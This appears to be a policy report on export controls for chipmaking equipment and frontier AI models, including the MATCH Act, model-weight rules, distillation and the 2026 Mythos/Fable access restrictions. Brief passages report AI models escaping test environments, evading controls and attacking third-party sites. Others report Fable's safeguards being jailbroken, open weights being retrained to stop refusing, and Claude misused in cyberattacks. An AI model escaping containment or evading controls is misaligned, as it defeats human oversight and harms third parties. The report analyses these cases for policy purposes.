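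In October 2022 the United States imposed broad controls on chipmaking tools for advanced Chinese factories, without waiting for its allies. American firms lost business that their foreign competitors could still take, so Washington needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to follow. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it.

Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023. The Dutch rule took effect on 1 September and covered ASML's more advanced immersion machines. Neither rule named China, so both governments could present their controls as general security measures, like those of the older regimes, although China was widely understood to be the target.

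In October 2023 the United States went further, using its own law to claim authority over sales of two older ASML immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, to advanced Chinese factories. The Netherlands updated its controls in September 2024 and took over the licensing of both models. The newsletter presents this as a success for flexible pressure. It was also a warning to the Dutch that the United States might control machines they did not.

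Washington's strongest tool is the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended the rule to more chipmaking equipment, but exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan because both countries had their own controls. The exemption rewarded them for cooperating and gave them a reason to continue, since they could lose it.

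### Sales, stockpiles and servicing

ASML's sales to China rose sharply after the new controls were introduced. The figures for 2025 and 2026 are from *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026).

| Year | China's share of ASML's sales |
|---|---|
| 2022 | About 14% |
| 2023 | About 26% |
| 2024 | About 36% |
| 2025 | 29.1% |
| 2026 (ASML's forecast) | About 20% |

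Chinese companies had good reason to buy before the rules became stricter. ASML also had old Chinese orders to fill, and in 2023 it could deliver more of them because some customers elsewhere had postponed theirs. The rise in deliveries to China therefore illustrates a drawback of announcing controls slowly, which is that buyers can use the time to stock up. It is not evidence that the controls failed to stop the most advanced machines.

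Much of the drop in China's share of ASML's sales in 2026 is due to growth elsewhere, driven by demand for AI chips. ASML sold about €32.7 billion of equipment and services in 2025, of which roughly €9.5 billion went to China. Sales reached a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). At that rate, annual sales would be about €47 billion, and China's 20 percent share would again be close to €9.5 billion. The actual total for the year may be lower, so sales to China have probably fallen somewhat.

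The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough of ASML's DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). If so, banning new sales would have little effect on them until about 2029. Ending ASML's maintenance would affect Chinese factories sooner, and IO+ reports that they would get fewer working chips per wafer within 12 to 18 months. That estimate is uncertain because Chinese engineers might learn to do more of the work or take parts from spare machines.

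The United States bars its toolmakers from servicing equipment in advanced Chinese factories, but the Netherlands and Japan still let ASML and Tokyo Electron do so, even for tools the companies could no longer sell there. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls this a major gap. Dutch rules also let ASML sell immersion machines to some Chinese customers (van Gerven, 2026, *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*).

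China has made progress with the chipmaking machines it already has, but replacing them is much harder. Its largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, uses imported immersion machines to make 7-nanometre chips, a fairly advanced type, without any EUV equipment. In April 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reported that China had no domestic equivalent for volume production, and that nobody had confirmed the country's own immersion machine was in production use. A Chinese EUV prototype was generating light by 2025 but had not produced working chips. Former ASML engineers reportedly helped to build it, taking their know-how with them as people did with the early centrifuges.

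### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. It would give allied suppliers 150 days, extendable once by up to 90 days, to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to control their exports itself. The Senate version would require this only if diplomatic options had been exhausted and further delay would materially harm American security.

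An early text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), would extend American jurisdiction to foreign-made equipment with any controlled American content. It would also cover equipment containing chips that American technology probably helped to make, which could include almost any modern machine. Its definition of servicing includes remote advice, training and software updates, and officials would refuse licences for all of these at the listed factories.

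The bill includes a test of foreign availability. Apart from the machines it lists by name, the controls would apply to equipment that China and the other named countries cannot make in high volume and to a comparable standard. The test is sensible, but officials would apply it as of the day the law passed. If Chinese firms caught up two years later, the equipment they could now make would still meet the definition, and allied firms could lose sales without delaying anyone. The law would expire after five years, which limits the problem.

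Later amendments made the burden less equal. The original bill also banned exports of cryogenic etching tools to all of China, which would have hurt American firms as well as Japanese ones. According to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*, lawmakers narrowed the bill after objections from allies and American technology companies. Tom's Hardware says this left immersion lithography machines, which American firms don't make, as the only equipment under a countrywide ban.

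ASML objects that it would lose a large market and help create a competitor. Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the restrictions would speed up China's development of rival technology. IO+ reports his estimate that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent, or just under €5 billion at 2025 sales. The earlier *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) put the sales at risk from the whole bill at up to $9 billion. Critics also point out that the United States still lets Nvidia sell some advanced AI chips to China while asking the Netherlands to give up sales of the machines that make them.

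The bill's supporters reply that American toolmakers have already given up this business and should not lose it to allied competitors. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that China couldn't make its own chips without the tools and probably wouldn't be able to for years. Supporters also say Chinese firms buy machines for older factories and then move them to advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). The bill would therefore restrict whole companies, not only particular factories.

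Dassen and Mast could both be right. A ban could hold back Chinese chipmakers for several years while guaranteeing customers for Chinese toolmakers that are not yet competitive. China was already spending heavily to replace foreign machines, so a stricter ban might not speed up that work much. The case for the ban is strongest if a delay in the next few years is worth more than keeping China dependent on ASML in the 2030s. Supporters have not shown this, and ASML has an obvious interest in concluding otherwise.

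Dutch ministers object mainly to how the United States would make the decision. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". He had said in June that the two countries shared the goal of keeping sensitive technology out of dangerous hands (Sterling and Alper, *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*). On the same trip he signed up to Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates AI supply chains, so the Netherlands was still willing to cooperate.

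By early December the EU had joined the dispute. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and that there was "no leakage" from Europe's controls, according to Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*. The second claim is hard to accept unless leakage means only illegal sales, because ASML can still service machines in advanced Chinese factories. France said the EU could still use any of its instruments in response.

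China has prepared to retaliate. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reports that China issued regulations in April allowing countermeasures against foreign laws it considers unlawfully extraterritorial. ASML could therefore face American penalties for servicing its Chinese customers and Chinese penalties for refusing. China also objected in November when Washington restricted remote access to advanced chips.

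Congress had not passed the MATCH Act by early December 2026. Its sponsors wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill, and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to discuss it with the Americans at the G20 summit in Miami that month.

### Speed, coverage and legitimacy in smaller groups

The three chip-tool exporting countries moved quickly by the standards of export control. The Dutch rule of September 2023 came less than 11 months after the American rules of October 2022, while Wassenaar has not adopted comparable controls in more than four years. But more than three years after the Dutch rule, the three governments still disagree about servicing and older machines. Working in a smaller group removes Russia's veto, but each member can still refuse to adopt stricter controls.

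A small group also needs to include the right suppliers. Three governments can cover nearly all advanced lithography. They have less control over etching and deposition, where Chinese firms such as AMEC and NAURA already sell equipment. No supplier dominates quantum technology as ASML dominates advanced lithography, so many more countries need to adopt matching controls. Each country that joins late gives buyers time to find another source.

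The damage to legitimacy is harder to measure. Members of the older regimes can tell a sceptical country that their lists apply to everyone, and that it may be able to join one day, as India and Mexico did. An allied group aimed at China can't credibly say this to China. SIPRI warns that controls aimed at particular states undermine the regimes and invite retaliation, as China's controls on critical minerals have shown. A small group therefore has to consider what its members buy from the target as well as what they sell to it.

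Some of these drawbacks come from how the United States has led the group rather than from the group's size. Washington offered CoCom's members aid as well as threats. The House text of the MATCH Act provides for officials to assess incentives for allies but includes no compensation. The 2024 licence exception is a better model where the exporter's main burden is paperwork. It would not be enough for ASML, which stands to lose billions of euros, so Washington would have to compensate for the restraint in some other way or expect the Dutch to keep resisting.

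## Defining a transfer of frontier AI and measuring how long a lead lasts

An AI model is a set of files that a recipient can copy, so a company that hands one over may be unable to count the copies or stop servicing them, both of which ASML can do with the chipmaking machines it sends to China. An agreement to restrain transfers of frontier models, the most capable at the time, therefore has to define which dealings count as a transfer. Its members also need to know how soon someone outside the agreement could match the models they withhold.

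### Four things a supplier can provide

A developer can hand over a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone with a copy can run the model. If the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, the model is called open-weight. The developer can instead keep the weights on its own servers and sell API access, which lets customers use the model over the network.

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on answers obtained through the API, a technique called distillation. The developer can also pass on its training know-how, meaning the code, the methods and the experience of the people who use them.

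| What the supplier provides | Can the recipient copy it? | Can the supplier recall it? | Can the supplier meter it? | Can the supplier inspect its use? | Restraint that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, perfectly | No | Not after delivery | Only with access to the recipient's computers | Delay |
| API access | No | Yes, by closing the account | Yes, request by request | Yes, though customers can hide who they are | Limits and safeguards |
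| Outputs usable for distillation | Yes | No | Only as the model produces them | Not once a rival trains on them | Limits |
| Training know-how | Yes, but people take time to learn it | No | No | Rarely | Delay |

A supplier could try to safeguard weights by installing them in a secure data centre abroad that it runs itself. This resembles black-box supply of an enrichment plant, and in both cases the host country could seize the building. Unlike seized centrifuges, which eventually break down, copied weights last indefinitely, so once they are out of its hands the supplier has controlled only the date of the transfer.

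API access is much easier to restrain. The supplier can check customers' identities, refuse dangerous requests, cap the number of requests and cut off an account the same day. These measures work only while customers have no open-weight model that does the job equally well.

Selling a company often transfers its know-how. Manus, a start-up that built AI agents in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in a Chinese news magazine. China's planning agency prohibited the deal in April 2026, and in August Manus said it was independent again. Undoing the purchase could not remove the knowledge that Meta's staff had gained in the meantime.

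### The precedent of encryption

Governments have tried before to control software that anyone can copy. For much of the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them, as a munition. It generally let companies export mass-market programs only if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 (2^16) times as much work to break as a 40-bit one.

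The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in January 1996. The export rules did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters published its source code in a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program.

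The threshold also became outdated. In 1995 a researcher in France broke a 40-bit key in eight days using idle computers. Three years later, a machine costing less than $250,000 broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made outside the United States, in 35 countries. In January 2000 the US government let companies export retail encryption of any strength to most of the world after a technical review.

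The controls did leave foreign customers with weaker encryption in their web browsers for years, and most probably never looked for anything better. But the people whose messages American intelligence most wanted to read could get PGP, so the controls mainly delayed strong encryption for ordinary users.

Published weights spread as easily as PGP did, but running them takes far more hardware than the home computer PGP ran on. A model with 2 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) takes up 1,000 gigabytes even when each number is compressed to four bits. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a recipient would need at least 13 of them to hold one copy of the model, more to run it well, and thousands to serve millions of users.

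Chip controls can therefore limit how widely a recipient uses a model it already has, but they do much less to stop a single attacker who can rent a few dozen chips. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips requires a licence for hardware going to a data centre that offers companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", the Commerce Department's measure of chip performance, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). WilmerHale calls this threshold, equal to roughly 760 H100s, notably low, but it is still dozens of times what one copy of a very large model needs.

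Encryption software is also a poor comparison because a substitute for it cost far less to make. The mathematics was public, and a few good programmers could write an equivalent program, whereas very few companies can afford to train a frontier model from scratch. Withholding weights should therefore delay recipients for longer than withholding encryption software did, unless someone else publishes a comparable model.

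### The American rule of January 2025

The United States published its first export control on model weights in January 2025, as part of a larger rule on AI chips. The control required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). It did not cover use through an API because the weights stayed with the supplier.

The rule exempted open-weight models. It also included what was in effect an automatic test of foreign availability. If someone published a model trained with more computing than the threshold, the threshold would rise, and closed models below the new level would no longer need a licence.

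The Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also claimed authority over some weights made abroad. Its *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) covered weights produced in a data centre that used controlled chips, as well as fine-tuned or compressed versions of those weights. Companies based in a short list of allied countries could receive controlled weights without an individual licence. To keep the weights in a third country, they had to use a facility that met specified security standards. BIS also warned cloud companies that helping a foreign customer train a model with controlled weights could make them party to a violation if the customer exported it unlawfully.

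These controls were never really tested, because in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the department said it would not enforce the rule. Some accounts, including ChinaTalk's, date the rescission to then, but the department issued the formal rescission on 15 November 2026, as part of its remote-access rule. That document dropped the controls on model weights and tightened those on the chips that run them. WilmerHale noted three days later that the rescission would take effect only on publication in the Federal Register, which had not yet happened.

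### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The Ministry of Commerce's announcement (商务部, 2026) says the controls do not cover technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. The technical tests are in an annex, and press and legal accounts disagree about how the tests combine.

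The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says the restriction would apply to models trained on "important data" that also have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank in the global top ten. It doesn't mention a computing threshold. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists training on important data separately. For the core technology of large models it gives three tests joined by "or":

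- at least 10^26 operations in training
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export

The Beijing firm JT&N reads the draft the same way. JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) adds that the important-data entry has its own exceptions, for example where such data make up no more than 0.1 percent of the training material and the developer meets further conditions. Those exceptions do not exempt a model from the other tests. Bloomberg seems to have merged two entries, and a model that meets any one of the three tests would need a licence whatever data its developer used.

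The draft covers a model's finished weights, key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for making training and use more efficient, whereas the American entry covered only the weights. Under the draft, a Chinese company that kept a model's weights at home but sold its training code abroad would still need a licence.

The ministry told reporters that, under the draft, installing a restricted model on foreign computers would count as an export, though a company using its own cloud abroad could get an automatic licence. API access, apps, online services and lightweight versions that run on a customer's device would not count as exports of the model, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua (谢 and 黄, 2026). The two governments thus distinguished in nearly the same way between using a model and possessing it. Neither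 definition covers who may train on the outputs.

Publishing weights in future is treated more leniently than selling them. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the exclusion applies to models that are already open, while new open releases could get an automatic licence. That would give Beijing a record of each release, and possibly a point at which it could later start refusing licences.

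One part of the proposal took effect immediately. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or pass control of it to a foreign owner. They must judge for themselves whether their technology is listed. ChinaTalk (2026) found no such interim system in earlier revisions of the catalogue, and interprets the requirement to register changes of control as writing the Manus decision into export law. The registration form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be aimed at open releases.

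Comments closed on 15 November. Two days later, Ding and Anderson still described the measures as a draft in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also described them as a draft in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), which it posted on 3 December but may have written earlier. Registration continues until the ministries put a final catalogue into effect.

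### Three models under both definitions

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 both have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but 荣 puts it in the global top ten. ChinaTalk, citing estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the threshold of 10^26 operations. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of that.

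| Model | Weights | January 2025 American rule | China's October 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Open | No licence: open, and below 10^26 | Meets the size test, but the published weights are excluded |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Closed | No licence: below 10^26 | Licence needed on size |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | No licence: open, and below 10^26 | Meets the ranking test, but the published weights are excluded |

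荣 concludes that the draft would not really restrict the two open models. That is right for the weights but too broad for the training data and training code, which, as ChinaTalk points out, companies usually keep back when they publish weights. If Moonshot wanted to sell its unpublished training methods to a foreign company, the draft would control the sale because of Kimi K3's size.

The American rule would not have covered any of the three models. Its threshold suited American developers, who had more chips, and Epoch estimates that some American models had exceeded 10^26 operations by early 2025. China's second and third tests cover models that Chinese companies have built.

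### How exporters could game the tests

Developers with few chips often use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model works on any one piece of text. A common approximation puts the number of training operations at six times the active parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments the model learns from. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, uses 60 billion of them at a time and trains on 40 trillion tokens:

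6 × (6 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13) ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 operations.

If all 2 trillion parameters were active, the same training would take about 4.8 × 10^26 operations. That design would be well above the computing threshold, while the other is far below it with the same number of parameters. The computing test therefore misses many of the efficient models that a company short of chips would build. A developer can also stop training just below the threshold and then get better answers by running the model longer on each question.

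The size test catches mixture-of-experts models but is easier to dodge, because a developer can choose to build a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. A company could also distill a restricted model into a smaller one and sell that instead. The smaller model might keep much of the ability that worried the regulator.

The ranking test keeps up with progress without anyone revising a numerical threshold. But the draft names no ranking organisation, and ChinaTalk notes that existing rankings often disagree. They can cover overall performance, specialised abilities, number of calls, safety or training efficiency, so a model could need a licence because it was popular or unusually safe. Officials could use that vagueness to restrict almost any successful model. An exporter could avoid the test by exporting a model before anyone has ranked it or by waiting until ten newer ones have overtaken it.

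Under both governments' rules for public technology, the simplest way to avoid control is to publish. ChinaTalk expected the draft to encourage companies to rush out large open models before it became final. According to Ding and Anderson, Alibaba instead released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. Its reasons may have been commercial or related to security, so the release is weak evidence about how the draft will work.

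The size test may soon cover ordinary models, since Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. China's commerce ministry has promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, according to IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

### How far behind open-weight models are

The usual measure of a lead is the number of months between the best closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. In January 2026 it compared countries and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight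 months in December 2025.

These figures don't show a trend, because they compare different groups of models over different periods. They also predate Kimi K3 and the other Chinese releases of summer 2026, which Bloomberg credits with significant progress in closing the gap. An agreement's members could reasonably plan for a lead of three to eight months, but should recheck that estimate with every major release.

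The lead is much longer when measured by training computation. In October 2026, Chinese developers were at least 20 months behind on this measure, since they had not reached a level that American models passed by early 2025. They were much closer in ability, probably because they used efficient designs and learned from what the leaders had already shown to be possible. A government that judged the lead by computing alone would overestimate how much time it had.

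The ability scores are biased too, and mostly make the lead look too short. Developers often use a model internally for months before releasing it, and some models never reach the public. Anthropic, an American developer, kept its Mythos Preview out of general release and gave it to selected organisations for defensive security work. Comparisons of public models miss that part of the lead. Follower companies may also train heavily for well-known tests and do less well on unfamiliar work.

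For an attacker, though, the lead may be shorter than the scores indicate. Someone who has downloaded the weights can retrain the model not to refuse requests, and no supplier can monitor its use or cut off access. An open model that scores slightly lower could therefore be more useful for a crime than a closed model with good safeguards. Ding and Anderson report CrowdStrike's finding that hackers used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries.

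An average is also a poor measure of a particular danger, such as finding software flaws or helping to make a pathogen. To assess that danger, governments have to test the model itself. Kimi K3 broke out of the testing environment when the AI Security Institute tested it, though it did not try to breach other companies' websites. Anthropic and OpenAI had reported over the summer that their own models evaded controls and attacked third-party sites. The similarity is worrying because anyone with enough hardware can run Kimi K3. But an escape depends on the environment's security as well as the model's capability, so it can't be converted into a lead in months.

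### Distillation

A company that wants to distil a stronger model writes a large set of questions in areas where it wants its own model to improve, such as programming. It sends them to the stronger model, collects the answers and removes the bad ones. Then it trains its own model to produce similar answers. If the stronger model shows its reasoning, the company can copy that too, which is often more useful than the answer alone.

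The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, which in February 2026 accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek to Congress the same month.

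China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) recounts that on 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency jointly accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation and recommended defences. American officials also spoke of investigations and sanctions. The ministry replied that Washington was sanctioning Chinese companies on "fabricated grounds".

Anthropic can see who sent the requests, or at least how the accounts behaved, but it can't see what the companies did with the answers. It also has a commercial interest in showing that its competitors depend on its work. Its description of the traffic is detailed enough to be credible, and Chinese denials have not explained the accounts, but it is much less certain how much ability the traffic transferred.

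A rough calculation suggests that distillation can't be the main source of these models' abilities. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would contain 32 billion tokens, about 0.1 percent of a training set of 30 trillion. The answers are far more useful per token than ordinary web text, especially late in training, when a developer teaches the model to reason or use tools. But the company still needs a strong model of its own to start from. Distillation probably shortens a capable follower's lag by some months and does little for a country without a large AI industry.

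This also limits what export controls can do. Closing API access to every customer in China would not stop distillation if the requests came through resellers elsewhere. Suppliers could hide their models' reasoning and cap each customer's volume. They could also share the signs of a suspicious account with one another, which would work like a denial notice.

### What a delay of months could be used for

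A delay of a few months is too short for most of the purposes that delay served in the Cold War, but it could be long enough to repair software. Suppose a new closed model can find serious flaws in widely used programs, and its developer gives early access to the companies that maintain those programs. Suppose also that, once a repair is available, the share of computers still exposed halves every two months. If an equally capable open-weight model appears after three months, about 35 percent of the computers are still exposed, compared with about 9 percent if it appears after seven months.

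Z.AI used a delay to carry out security reviews and warn organisations about flaws in their systems before it made its GLM-5.3 model open-weight in August 2026. A delay could also give outside testers time to examine a model before anyone can copy it, or let banks and hospitals prepare for more convincing fraud. Someone has to be ready to do this work during the delay, or the same attacks will simply happen later.

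Some defences take much longer to build. Governments can't develop and stockpile new vaccines or replace old control systems in power stations within eight months. Where defences take this long, a short delay helps mainly when it leads governments to start earlier, for example because a restricted test has shown officials what the next open model will be able to do.

The lead also limits how much one group of suppliers can achieve by waiting. If outsiders are seven months behind, holding back a model for five months gives defenders five extra months. Holding it back for a year gives them only seven, because an open-weight equivalent becomes available after seven months. To gain the other five, the suppliers would have to persuade the open model's developers to wait as well.

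## How governments and companies limited access to frontier models in 2025 and 2026

By early December 2026, American and Chinese developers had not agreed to wait for one another. Companies and governments had still limited access to frontier models several times, usually acting alone and sometimes through a private arrangement between one government and one company.

### Limits that companies set themselves

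The simplest way to limit access is by country. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to any company more than half owned by firms based in countries it doesn't serve. After that, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could no longer become a customer without hiding its ownership.

A company barred by an ownership rule could still gain access dishonestly, as the 24,000 fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's distillation complaint suggest. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* also cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude, Anthropic's commercially available model, to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets in late 2025. An ownership rule probably works much better on ordinary businesses, which need contracts and invoices, than on spies.

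In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a few chosen organisations first and to others later. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019 because it feared that people would use such systems for disinformation. It published larger and larger versions so that outsiders could assess each one, and released the full model about nine months after announcing it.

In April 2026, Anthropic applied the same idea to a more dangerous ability. Under Project Glasswing, it gave access to its Mythos model to a few dozen cybersecurity vendors and large technology companies and to the US government, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). These recipients were to find and repair flaws in their own systems before anyone else could use a similar model. OpenAI has run similar schemes, including Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak, for security specialists.

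Each company chose its own partners, conditions and dates. According to RUSI, security researchers complained that they didn't understand what kind of access they had received. A limited release can also be good business because it advertises the model's power, and some observers dismissed the Mythos release as a publicity stunt. Defenders could use the extra time whatever Anthropic's motives were. But a company that limits a release on its own can lift the limit whenever a competitor's product makes keeping it costly.

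### The American directive of June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit their most advanced models for up to 30 days of government review before release. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that the period had been 90 days until companies lobbied against it. The order created no licensing requirement, and a classified threshold determines which models it covers.

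Anthropic gave the government an early look at Fable 5 and released it to the public on 9 June. Fable 5 is essentially Mythos 5 with added safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. HSF Kramer says the company had 90 minutes to comply.

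Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have been enough, because a Canadian working in California also counted as a foreign national.

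The government didn't explain its concern in the letter. According to press reports summarised in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had told senior officials that researchers could get around Fable's safeguards and then use the model to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

Anthropic disputed this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the method was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular program's code and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable without discovering a universal jailbreak, a method that would unlock a wide range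 of its cyber abilities.

If that description is right, the directive didn't delay anyone looking for those particular flaws, because they could have used GPT-5.5, which the government left on sale. Officials may have feared that a narrow jailbreak would lead to a broader one and expose abilities that GPT-5.5 lacked. Outsiders can't settle the question, because the government didn't publish its evidence and Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem. The two sides were also in court over the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which makes it harder to be sure that the directive was only about the model.

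Washington relaxed the controls in two steps.

| Date in 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Back for a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure | Still off |
| 30 June | Controls lifted | Controls lifted |
| 1 July | Anthropic and the government planning access for more partners, including foreign ones | Back for users worldwide |

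The 26 June exemption also covered foreign employees of the chosen organisations and of Anthropic. It let Mythos, the more dangerous model, return before Fable. This followed the usual logic of export licensing, since officials could vet a short list of organisations using Mythos, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable.

The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality. If the government issues a similar order, the company may be able to cut off only foreign nationals.

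OpenAI also held back its next models, the GPT-5.6 series, that June. At the government's request, it released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials, and called this a "short-term step". For a few days, the two leading American developers were both restricting their newest models. A restraint agreement would aim for that result, but the companies had made no promises to each other. Each had dealt with the government separately, so officials could have cleared one company's model and left its rival waiting.

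### The dispute over legal authority

Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions. One lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach a foreign military intelligence service. The department has sent such letters to individual companies before, including for Nvidia's chips.

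Mayer Brown finds three weaknesses in the legal case. The first is that the department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology; the January 2025 rule covered only weights. Export law defines technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't identify any such item.

The second weakness matters most for API access. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export if the technology and source code were not transferred. Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote use, which suggests that the department lacked that power. The third weakness is that the military intelligence provision concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, while the letter applied to every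 foreigner. Mayer Brown does accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but Legion LegalTech, a customer whose Canadian staff had lost access to Fable, sued to have the directive cancelled. It argued partly that the government had exceeded its authority. Washington lifted the controls within about a week of the first reports of the lawsuit, which may have left the court with little to decide.

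The department could avoid some of these problems by publishing a general control with technical criteria. Mayer Brown suggests using the existing holding category for newly controlled items. A general control would also apply to Anthropic's competitors, so a customer couldn't avoid it by switching to another American supplier.

### Trusted partners and the Five Eyes statement

Allied governments had learned that they could suddenly lose access to a model. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the directive blocked it within days. Because the directive covered all foreigners, it also shut out institutions that were helping to make the models safer, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release.

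At the G7 summit in Evian, France, later that month, officials discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries access to the most capable models. RUSI reports that European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, but did not discuss the directive and reached no firm conclusion. The first trusted partners to regain access to Mythos, on 26 June, were all American organisations. The proposal therefore influenced the debate more than it changed who had access, although Anthropic began arranging access for foreign partners in July.

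Such a scheme divides recipients into favoured and unfavoured groups. It would restrain transfers only if every important supplier kept the same list, but the discussions at Evian mainly concerned American models. RUSI also asks who would set the tiers, on what published criteria, and how an excluded country could appeal.

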